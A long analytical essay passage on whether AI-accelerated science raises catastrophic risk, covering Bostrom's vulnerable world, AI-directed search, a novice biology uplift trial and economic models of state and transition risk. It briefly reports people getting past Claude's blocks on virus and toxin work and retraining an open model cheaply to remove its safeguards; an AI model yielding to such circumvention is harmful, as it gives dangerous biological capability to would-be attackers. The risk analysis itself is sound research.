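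Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This works best when the purpose of a request is clear. Somebody who asks for a more stable protein or a stronger material may have a good reason, a bad one, or a good one with unforeseen consequences. The model can refuse only if it or its developer recognizes the danger, which is hardest for risks in the catch-all entry.

A third option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A model trained without data on a family of pathogens should be worse at designing new members of it, but also worse at detecting when one of its designs resembles known members. Leaving the data out may therefore weaken safety screening during the search. Developers also have to believe that material is dangerous before they can exclude it.

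None of these measures helps much if the people who most need screening can avoid it. In the example with one hostile search in a thousand, suppose everyone except the hostile users adopts a screen that removes 98 per cent of dangerous results. The overall multiplier falls only from six to five. If the screen also covers the hostile users, perhaps because everybody has to order materials from the same few suppliers, the multiplier falls to about 0.12. This is a strong argument for placing at least one screen at the point where a design has to be made into a physical object. Such a screen does not help with a dangerous idea or program that needs no special materials.

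Aiming the search at protection can lower the multiplier. A search for proteins that capture a virus still samples extremes, but these are proteins unusually good at capturing it. The search can also have harmful by-products, since learning how to block something often involves learning how it works. But Bostrom's principle requires only that protective work be less likely to produce dangers than the work it replaces, which seems likely in most cases.

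### Does AI keep science on familiar ground?

AI may also change which fields researchers choose. If it draws them towards well-studied fields, where earlier work has already revealed the main dangers, they may encounter fewer unforeseen risks.

The largest study of natural science gives some support for the first half of this argument. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six disciplines and used a language model to identify about 311,000 that had used AI. They represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured the width of the region a sample of papers covered. The region was 4.63 per cent narrower for papers that used AI than for others. This is a difference in spread, so it does not mean that 4.63 per cent of topics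 disappeared.

The work that cited a typical AI paper covered 3.46 per cent more ground than the work that cited other papers, so narrower individual papers were not the cause. But papers citing the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's results. The concentration followed the supply of data, regardless of how much funding a topic received or how influential it had been. Hao and colleagues compare this to searching under a lamp post.

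They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and most of their evidence comes from older forms of AI. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) reached a similar result by a different method. It used a language model to read the abstracts of 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 and separate those that used AI from those that only mentioned it. The works that used AI were concentrated in a few topics and relied more on conventional statistics. The two studies used the same database, so they are not fully independent.

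Tang and Yang tested modern AI agents more directly. They gave each agent five related papers and asked for a new research idea, often with explicit instructions to be original. Most of the agents could also search for other papers. Altogether they collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas and compared them with human papers, using the distance between texts as a measure of how different they were:

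| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between works in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were 7.5 per cent less spread out than the human papers, and stayed about a fifth closer to where they started. Using several models did not solve the problem, because ideas from different models also overlapped. Four of the five models were small, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the largest gap in spread, so the narrowing is not just a weakness of small models.

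The comparison may exaggerate how adventurous people are. The human papers in the second and third rows only had to cite one of the starting papers, and researchers often cite work on other subjects in passing, whereas an agent's idea was supposed to build on all five. The agent's design also affects the distance. Ideas that a model wrote in one attempt lay 0.265 from the starting papers, while those that several agents discussed and revised lay 0.382 away, much closer to the human figure.

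Some evidence also suggests that AI makes research more original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) examined more than a million papers and defined creative work as both novel and influential. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be among the most creative tenth. Those that applied an existing AI tool mostly combined familiar knowledge in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem introduced more new concepts. Part of this advantage may come from AI being fashionable, because the study measured influence by citations, and Castro-Torres and colleagues argue that AI papers are cited more than they deserve.

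These results are compatible because each paper can combine ideas more unusually while the papers together cover fewer areas. For the urn model, unusual combinations matter at least as much as breadth, since two harmless inventions may be dangerous together. A search confined to familiar areas could still be the first to combine two technologies that have existed for decades.

Fields with plenty of data are not necessarily safe either. Suppose research is split evenly between data-rich and data-poor fields, and AI moves a tenth of all research into the data-rich ones, making the split 60 to 40. If draws in data-rich fields are twice as likely to be dangerous as draws elsewhere, the shift multiplies the overall chance of a dangerous draw by about 1.07. If they are half as likely, it multiplies that chance by about 0.93. Both effects are tiny compared with the invented multiplier of 50 for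 a search that favours potency. Biology has some of the richest data of any science and some of the most worrying risks, so it would be unwise to count on the lower multiplier.

The narrowing may not last either. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) discusses two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills the gaps between things people already know. Moderately capable AI makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it. They turn to more novel research only when AI becomes capable enough to bridge wide gaps. If this is right, today's narrowing is poor evidence of how research would change under AI systems that produce a century of progress in a decade.

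### Could AI find hazards that people would not?

Some sets of possibilities are too large for people or computers to test completely. For example, there are about 10^130 possible proteins made of 100 amino acids. Discoveries in such a set depend on which parts are searched, and an AI model may lead researchers to designs that human intuition would not suggest. Without AI, a dangerous design of this kind could remain undiscovered indefinitely.

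So far, there is little evidence that AI often finds things people would not. The agents that Tang and Yang tested stayed close to existing papers. Even the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 had apparently been known to a group in Copenhagen for more than a year. A discovery that people would have made a little later affects the rate multiplier, but it is not evidence that AI reaches different parts of the urn.

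In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Kent, 2026), the physicist Adrian Kent argues that there may be undiscovered physics beyond quantum theory, and that it might allow much more powerful computers and therefore much more powerful AI. He gives a 10 per cent chance that physicists will discover types of measurement that quantum theory does not allow. He puts the chance that such measurements make computing much more powerful at 4 per cent in theory, but only 1 per cent in the medium term.

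These are Kent's personal estimates, and he acknowledges that many readers will find them high. The physicist Renato Renner has bet him 100 cases of wine against one that physics will not go beyond standard quantum measurement by 2040. Kent also sees no plausible reason to expect new physics to provide another way of releasing energy, which is mildly reassuring about the risk of a real version of easy nukes.

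Kent would much prefer humans to make the discovery while they are still designing AI systems and can build in safeguards. If AI systems made it after they had begun to design themselves, people might have little influence over how those systems used it. The danger of the discovery would therefore depend partly on who made it and when. Kent suggests that humans may have about 30 years left to steer fundamental physics.

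But Kent's argument does not show that AI would find something beyond human reach, since he assumes that people could make this discovery and urges them to try. It is also unclear whether an early human discovery would be safer, because once physicists had published it, any AI company could use it to build more powerful systems, whether or not the safeguards were ready. Kent's preference depends on people being able to steer AI development, and he describes expert opinion on whether they can as ranging "from hubris to despair".

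His proposal that physicists systematically test quantum theory in conditions nobody has tried raises a different concern about directed search. An AI system that chose experiments for their chance of producing an anomaly would favour such conditions. The cosmic-ray argument for the safety of colliders would not cover conditions that nature has never produced.

Around 2000, Kent criticized physicists who found it reassuring that a collider had at most a 2 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth. With the population of the time, that limit still allowed an expected loss of about 100,000 lives. An AI system that ranked experiments only by scientific interest would give an experiment the same score whether or not it carried that risk.

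## How AI lowers the skill needed to use a dangerous technology

A technology can become more dangerous without any new discovery if more people learn to use it. Nuclear weapons count as a grey ball partly because only nine states have them and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has had one. If anyone with a battery could set one off, as in Bostrom's easy-nukes scenario, they would be a black ball. Because a ball's colour depends on who can use the technology, AI can move an existing technology closer to being a black ball by reducing the skill, money or teamwork it requires.

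### Where motive meets ability

For technologies that individuals or small groups could misuse, Bostrom looks at the overlap between the people able to cause destruction and the "apocalyptic residual", the few who would do so even if they suffered greatly for it. He expects the residual to include people driven by hatred, revenge or delusion, and some who just want to see what would happen. After a first attack, people everywhere would also be familiar with the idea.

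Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that people who want to carry out a biological attack have so far rarely had the expertise and resources to do it. It quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who worries that AI could close this gap by supplying intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people.

Suppose that one person in a million belongs to the residual, that skill and motive are unrelated, and that a single attacker is enough to devastate civilization. The danger then depends heavily on how many people can use the technology:

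| People able to use it | Expected number who are also in the residual | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

If trained experts are less likely than other people to have such motives, the first row overstates the danger, and spreading the skill increases the danger even more.

Reducing the number of people with destructive motives helps most when few people have the skill to use the technology. If 10,000 people can use it, halving the share with destructive motives cuts the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If 100 million can, about 50 potential attackers remain and the chance hardly changes. Bostrom suggests screening job applicants at specialist laboratories more closely in the first years after a discovery, while only specialists can use it. Screening would be less useful if AI let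 people outside those laboratories do the same work.

### Why halving the residual might achieve so little

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. The number of attackers needed to reach his threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths would be 1,200 if each killed a million people, 12 if each killed 100 million, and only one if a single attacker could kill everybody. Bostrom suggests treating such possibilities as roughly equally likely. This is a **log-uniform prior**, which gives every tenfold range for the number of attackers, such as 1 to 10 or 100 to 1,000, the same probability.

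He does not spell out the arithmetic, but a simple version reproduces his figures. Let *A* be the number of people in the residual, and suppose the number of attackers needed is somewhere between 1 and *A*. If it were higher, the residual could not devastate civilization in the first place. Halving the residual prevents the disaster only if the number needed is between *A*/2 and *A*. Under the log-uniform prior, the chance of that is

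log 2 / log *A*.

Under Bostrom's prior, halving the residual would reduce the risk by 10 per cent if the residual is 1,000 people, 7.7 per cent if it is 8,000 and 5 per cent if it is a million. An ordinary uniform prior would give 50 per cent, so Bostrom's pessimism about changing people's motives depends on his choice of prior.

It also depends on how many attackers would succeed. If only one in a thousand of those 8,000 people could make the technology work, eight attackers would succeed, and halving that number would cut the risk by a third.

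Help from AI would increase the number of successful attackers, possibly by much more than a factor of two. If the number needed could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with the same log-uniform prior, the probability that eight would be enough is about 23 per cent. It rises to about 48 per cent for 80 attackers and about 73 per cent for 800. Each tenfold increase in successful attackers adds 25 percentage points, while halving their number removes only 7.5.

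### Recipes for ruin

In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) calls a technology a "recipe for ruin" if it is cheap and easy to make and deploy and could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of people. He equates the existence of such a recipe with the vulnerable world hypothesis, but the hypothesis is broader. Bostrom's threshold is 15 per cent, and a safe first strike or worse global warming could devastate civilization even if no recipe for ruin existed.

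Nielsen says nobody yet knows of a catastrophic technology that is easy to make. His candidates include an engineered virus and mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognize them. Many of the scientists who were working towards mirror life have publicly abandoned that work. Another candidate involves a simple nuclear bomb. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to build one that was so simple he did not want to describe it. At least two people later produced plausible designs, but apparently nobody built them, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

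None of these candidates currently fits the definition. Nielsen acknowledges that nobody knows whether the virus he imagines could exist, and that easy bombs would not directly threaten extinction. In an earlier essay, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he argued that a deep understanding of nature almost inevitably brings destructive powers along with useful ones, and that humans may not yet be clever enough to find a recipe for ruin. That is a reason not to rule out such a recipe, but it doesn't show how likely one is. Perhaps every sufficiently destructive technology requires rare materials, a large team or years of practice.

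Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that some people would want to use such a recipe, which some sceptics doubt. The sect's leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse, and by the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific expertise. According to a historian he cites, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, yet the sect's attacks killed only dozens. Aum was more competent than most groups with such aims. Nielsen sees the power AI gives people as its main danger, and he fears that it could greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

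### Can AI teach a novice laboratory work?

The best evidence on whether AI provides that competence is a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received training in safety and in using AI, but not in the biology.

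The models ran without their safety filters. This makes the trial a more realistic test of what a determined attacker could do, since, according to Nielsen, the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to give far more dangerous help.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three central tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
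|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What experts and superforecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| What happened | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded without AI and four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). But with so few successes, the trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting that effect.

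The results for smaller steps look somewhat better for AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The results of an earlier pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also tended to favour AI, but the pilot had only ten participants.

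AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions and programming tasks. AI made them 4.16 times as accurate, according to the trial comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

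The trial was easier than a real attempt in that the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in that participants had limited hours and could not ask anyone for help. The trial is therefore a useful measure of how much AI helped these novices, but a poor estimate of how many people could make a weapon.

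### What newer models may change

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. If that was the main obstacle, improving the written advice would not help much. But Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. They report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might have a different result, though novices would still have to carry out the advice correctly.

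Nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The developer, Reflection, compared its Beam model with an existing one, Kimi K3, and found no statistically significant difference. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices. That conclusion is too strong, because comparing two AI models does not measure how much either adds to an ordinary internet search, and a very small trial can miss a large effect. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

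Even if a future trial found that AI greatly increased novices' success in the laboratory, the risk of an outbreak might rise by less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This seems reasonable, since an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

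### Experts may gain more than novices

One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), points out that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Trials of expert teams working on new weapons would be much harder to design, partly because success at original research is harder to define.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how much AI helps each type of user separately. A lone attacker mainly gets information and help with troubleshooting, and may still fail at the physical work. An organized group can divide the work among people with different skills. Insiders at a laboratory may already have a way past its checks. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

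Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that when trained scientists use AI to look for genetic changes that make a pathogen more dangerous, it amplifies their expertise instead of replacing it. The article also describes five cases, which Anthropic reported in September 2026, of researchers trying to use its Claude model for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some got around the model's restrictions after it blocked their first requests. The researchers' intentions are hard to judge because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics.

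### New hazards and new users

AI can raise the risk by finding new dangerous technologies or by helping more people use known ones. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* draws a similar distinction between giving more people access to biological design tools and "raising the ceiling" on what experts can do with them.

Only a new discovery directly adds a hazard that nobody had conceived. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial were attempting procedures that specialists already knew. If AI had helped them greatly, analysts would have had reason to raise the probability of an engineered pandemic, which is already on most lists of catastrophes, but little reason to change the catch-all entry for unlisted risks. An AI-directed search that found a new mechanism of harm would bear directly on that entry.

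The distinction is less clear when somebody invents an easier way to do something old, such as enriching uranium. The new method would count as a new ball. An AI tutor that explained the existing method better could increase the number of people with bombs by a similar amount without adding a ball.

Spreading known skills can also create an unforeseen hazard if it lets many more people combine them. Suppose one person in a thousand has skill X, one in a thousand has skill Y, and the two are unrelated. About 8,000 people in the world then have both. If AI makes each skill a hundred times as common, one person in ten has each, and about 80 million people have both, ten thousand times as many as before. If combining X and Y can produce something dangerous that nobody has thought of, someone is then much more likely to discover it.

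The real increase would probably be smaller, because people with one of the skills often have related ones, and teams can already combine their members' skills. But someone who gets a missing skill from an AI system does not have to recruit people who share their destructive aim and will keep it secret.

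## Whether faster discovery raises total risk or brings it forward

In the earlier estimates, making ten times as many draws in the same number of years raised the risk of drawing a black ball. But if people would have made the same discoveries later anyway, faster discovery may only bring the extra risk forward. It could even reduce the total risk by getting the world through a dangerous period sooner.

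### State risk and transition risk

**State risk** builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals carry this kind of risk, since a war could start in any year in which they exist. **Transition risk** comes from making or introducing a new technology, and the world faces it once. The strangelet disaster would be an example, because the experiment either destroys the planet or doesn't, however long physicists wait before trying it. A new pathogen can carry both risks, since it might escape from the laboratory that first makes it, and once the recipe is public, somebody could use it in any later year.

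Both kinds of risk can be added up in the same way. Let δ be the hazard rate. In a very short time d*t*, the chance of a catastrophe is δ d*t*, so the chance of getting through is 1 − δ d*t*, which is almost exactly e^(−δ d*t*). Surviving a long period means getting through every short one, so the chances multiply and the exponents add:

chance of survival = e^(−*X*), where *X* = ∫ δ d*t*.

*X* is the hazard rate summed over time. It is not a probability and can be greater than 1. If *X* is 2, the chance of survival is 13.5 per cent.

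As in the earlier hazard-rate example, a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year gives a risk of 9.5 per cent over a century, with *X* at 0.1. If AI compresses the same progress into a decade, *X* is only 0.01 and the risk is 1.0 per cent. If the century also brings ten new technologies, each with a one-off risk of 0.5 per cent, they add a combined risk of 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9 per cent, whether they arrive over a hundred years or ten. With both kinds of risk, the total is 13.9 per cent for the slow century and 5.8 per cent for the fast decade.

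This comparison covers the same amount of progress over different numbers of years. After its fast decade, the world still has 90 years of the century left. If the state risk stays at 0.1 per cent a year, it will add up to 9.5 per cent by the end of the century, just as in the slow case. Faster progress reduces state risk only if it leads to a safer level of technology.

### Moving through technology faster

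The economist Phil Trammell, who suggested the logarithmic formula for research progress, worked out the general case with Leopold Aschenbrenner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, first assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. They then add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of years:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) × (d*t*/d*A*) d*A*.

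The term d*t*/d*A* is the time the world spends at each level. Doubling the speed of progress halves that time, and so halves the contribution of every level the world passes through at the higher speed. This holds even if the hazard rate is rising, so people living through the acceleration might see the danger grow each year while the chance of long-term survival improves.

If *X*, the hazard summed over all time, is finite, speeding up reduces it. If *X* is infinite, because the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain in the long run and a temporary acceleration cannot make it more likely. A permanent stop also makes catastrophe certain, since any constant hazard above zero adds up to infinity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs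 of the twentieth century again.

The argument is correct if technology alone determines the hazard. But it gives no reason to think that *X* is finite, and it is only about whether a catastrophe ever happens.

### Why the risk by 2050 can rise anyway

Most forecasts of catastrophe cover a period that ends on a set date. Suppose that in 2026 the world has 40 years' worth of progress to make at a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe a year, then another 40 years' worth at 1 per cent a year, after which it is safe. The more dangerous period begins in 2066 at normal speed and in 2046 at double speed. The first row of the table shows the result. The next two rows change how the danger ends, and the last replaces the state risk with ten one-off risks of 0.5 per cent each, which come once a decade at normal speed.

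| | By 2050, normal speed | By 2050, double speed | Ever, normal speed | Ever, double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress ends the danger | 2.4% | 5.8% | 36% | 20% |
| The danger never ends | 2.4% | 5.8% | 100% | 100% |
| The danger ends in 2106, whatever the speed | 2.4% | 5.8% | 36% | 46% |
| Ten one-off risks | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Doubling the speed raises the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 in every row, but the risk of one ever happening falls in the first row, rises in the third and stays the same in the other two. So we can't tell from a forecast for 2050 whether faster progress is safer overall. In the first row, the faster world has the higher cumulative risk until 2084, when the slower world's risk catches up.

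The third row differs from the first only in what ends the danger. In the first row, the danger ends when technology reaches a certain level, perhaps because someone has invented a protection. In the third, it ends on a fixed date, perhaps because a treaty takes 80 years to negotiate no matter how fast science moves. Doubling the speed then lengthens the dangerous period from 40 years to 60.

### Wealth and the willingness to pay for safety

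Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main reason for expecting the hazard to fall is that people will pay more for safety as they get richer. In their second model, a society could consume *A* in total but chooses to consume only a share *x* of it, giving up the rest to reduce risk. It might ban a profitable but dangerous process, for instance, or spend money on detecting pandemics. The hazard rate is

δ = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β.

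Better technology raises the hazard and greater sacrifice lowers it. The model's assumption is that β is larger than α, and the simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2. If technology doubles while the society keeps its old level of consumption, *x* halves and the hazard falls by half (2 × 1/4 = 1/2), so the society can become safer without becoming poorer.

A planner chooses *x* to maximize people's well-being, giving less weight to the future. While the society is poor, extra consumption is so valuable that the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As the society grows richer, extra consumption is worth less and people have more to lose, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this inverted U an existential risk **Kuznets curve**, after a similar curve that economists use to relate pollution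 to economic growth.

The hazard can fall fast enough for long-term survival only if γ is greater than 1. This parameter measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1.5, doubling consumption makes a further unit worth about a third as much. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow because the sum of 1/*t* over all future years is infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies in support of a value above 1.

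Their simulation starts in 1949. Its hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and begins to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because the world skips ten years with a hazard of a little over 0.1 per cent each. A permanent tenfold acceleration would raise it far more. A 65 per cent chance of survival means that *X* is 0.43, and passing through every level ten times as fast would reduce *X* to 0.043. The risk would then fall from 35 per cent to about 4 per cent, provided that policy at each level was at least as strict as before.

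That proviso is the model's weakest point. A single planner sets policy for everyone, responds immediately to each new level of technology and can make people comply. The planner may care little about the distant future, but is never outvoted or deceived and never competes with another planner. These assumptions are almost the opposite of Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition, so the model largely excludes the circumstances in which he expects devastation. Someone could therefore accept the model's mathematics and still expect faster discovery to be disastrous in the real world.

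Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of what can happen if policy does not respond. The hazard is *A* × *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* falls over time as (1 + *t*)^(−2) whatever happens to technology. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the cumulative hazard *X* is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5 per cent. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain. They conclude that slowing technology reduces long-term risk only if policy fails badly enough, for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that policy on existential risk is already far from optimal.

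Evidence that societies become more cautious as they grow richer is encouraging but indirect. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, by the economist Matt Clancy, finds that the data are consistent with societies increasingly putting safety ahead of growth. Clancy also discusses Aschenbrenner's earlier model, in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. In that model, faster growth makes each year more dangerous, but it can still reduce total risk by letting people afford much more safety sooner.

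People still spend very little specifically on preventing existential catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of about $100 million in 2020, roughly 0.0001 per cent of world output. They think this greatly understates the total sacrifice for safety, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending on smaller disasters. Even so, safety spending motivated by fear of particular disasters may do little about risks that nobody has thought of.

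*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents a less hopeful model. In one version, the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises slowly but for as long as people get richer. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent a year and rises by 0.1 percentage points whenever the logarithm of consumption rises by 1. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the risk over 50 years is 7.2 per cent. With growth of 20 per cent a year, it is 26 per cent. Catastrophe is eventually certain at either growth rate, so faster growth only brings it forward.

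The two formulas differ on whether the hazard ever starts to fall. We cannot use historical records to tell which is right, because in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation the hazard has not yet started to fall. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety, which would make sense under either formula.

### When simultaneous discoveries are more dangerous

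Drawing from Bostrom's urn looks more like transition risk, since each draw is dangerous when somebody makes it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each discovery carries the same risk however many others happen at once, so the speed of progress doesn't affect the total risk. Discoveries that come together are more dangerous if ζ is greater than 1 and safer if it is less than 1.

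For the ten technologies with a risk of 0.5 per cent each, making discovery ten times as fast multiplies their contribution to *X* by 10^(ζ − 1). Their combined risk rises from 4.9 to 14.7 per cent if ζ is 1.5, and falls to 1.6 per cent if ζ is 0.5.

There are plausible reasons for either. A safety inspector will probably miss more when visiting ten laboratories than when visiting one, and two new technologies may interact before anyone understands either. But some precautions cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is testing wastewater for signs of a pandemic, which works equally well however many laboratories might have caused it. No one has measured ζ, and it may differ between fields.

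A later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), examines what speed of progress would minimize total risk and finds that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that speed, faster growth increases both prosperity and safety. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post about the paper, the safest speed may be finite if transition risk grows more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

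A simple calculation shows why. Take the century from the first example, with a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year and ten transition risks that add 0.05 to *X* at normal speed. At *m* times normal speed,

*X* = 0.1/*m* + 0.05 × *m*^(ζ − 1).

The first term falls as progress speeds up, and the second rises if ζ is greater than 1. The table includes only the risk from that century's worth of progress.

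| Speed of progress | ζ = 1 | ζ = 1.5 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Normal | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Double | 9.5% | 11.4% | 13.9% |
| Ten times | 5.8% | 15.5% | 40% |

With ζ at 1, faster is always safer. The safest speed is about 2.5 times normal with ζ at 1.5, and about 1.4 times normal with ζ at 2. At both of these higher values, a modest speed-up reduces the risk and a tenfold one increases it. Today's rate multiplier for technology as a whole is probably no more than 1.3, but AI that produced a century of progress in a decade would raise it to ten. Evidence that past growth has been safe, or even that slightly faster growth would be safer, therefore would not show that a tenfold acceleration is safe.

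Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version finds that good policy can make speed safer even if ζ is well above 1. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration reduces total transition risk if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the values from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the limit is 5. When several dangerous experiments are under way, the planner adopts a stricter policy that covers all of them at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates this benefit, since every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

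People avoid a dangerous discovery's transition risk entirely if they never make the discovery, but making it 20 years later leaves the risk in place. A world with only transition risk would therefore be safest if it stopped inventing. Delaying a black ball reduces the chance that it ever destroys civilization only if the delay leads to better precautions or to a decision never to draw it.

### What people lose if the end comes sooner

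Bringing a catastrophe forward does harm even if it doesn't make the catastrophe more likely. The philosopher Toby Ord examines this in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines a burst of progress that permanently puts everything, from science to moral norms, one year ahead of where it would have been. The value of this advance depends on what eventually ends humanity.

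Suppose the quality of life is 100 this year and rises by 1 each year, reaching 199 in the hundredth and last year. A burst of progress then moves everything ahead by one year. If the end comes on a fixed date, as it would with an asteroid, people skip the year at 100 and gain a year at 200, so the total rises by 100. But if progress itself causes the end, such as through a weapon that kills everyone soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year early. People skip the year at 100 without gaining the year at 200, so the total falls by 100. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that gets better as it goes on.

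Ord takes no position on which kind of end is more likely. He stresses that he is not arguing against progress, which may still be better than stagnation. He criticizes economists for usually avoiding the question by assuming that progress continues forever, so that there is always a later, better year to bring forward.

In Ord's terms, if a black ball destroys civilization at once, faster progress brings the end forward. The last row of the 2050 table gives a risk of 4.9 per cent at either speed, but in the histories that end badly, faster discovery means that people die sooner. If the catastrophe comes in 2040 instead of 2090, people alive today who die in it could lose years or decades of life.

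Faster progress can also shorten civilization's life expectancy without changing its chance of surviving forever. If stagnation meant a constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, civilization would last 1,000 years on average. If progress quickly led to a permanent hazard of 1 per cent a year, it would last about 100. The chance of surviving forever is zero in both cases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can have this effect when γ is less than 1.

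Clancy's paper weighs such losses against what science provides in the meantime. Faster science makes people richer and healthier sooner, but it also brings forward a "time of perils", and Clancy takes figures for the danger from a forecasting tournament. Invented numbers are enough to show how the comparison works:

1. Medical progress reduces the share of people who die each year by 0.005 percentage points annually. Being a year ahead therefore saves 0.005 per cent of the population each year, or 0.25 per cent over 50 years.
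2. The time of perils begins a year earlier. If it kills an average of 0.1 per cent of the population a year, the extra year costs 0.1 per cent.
3. The benefit is two and a half times the cost. They would be equal if the perils killed 0.25 per cent a year.

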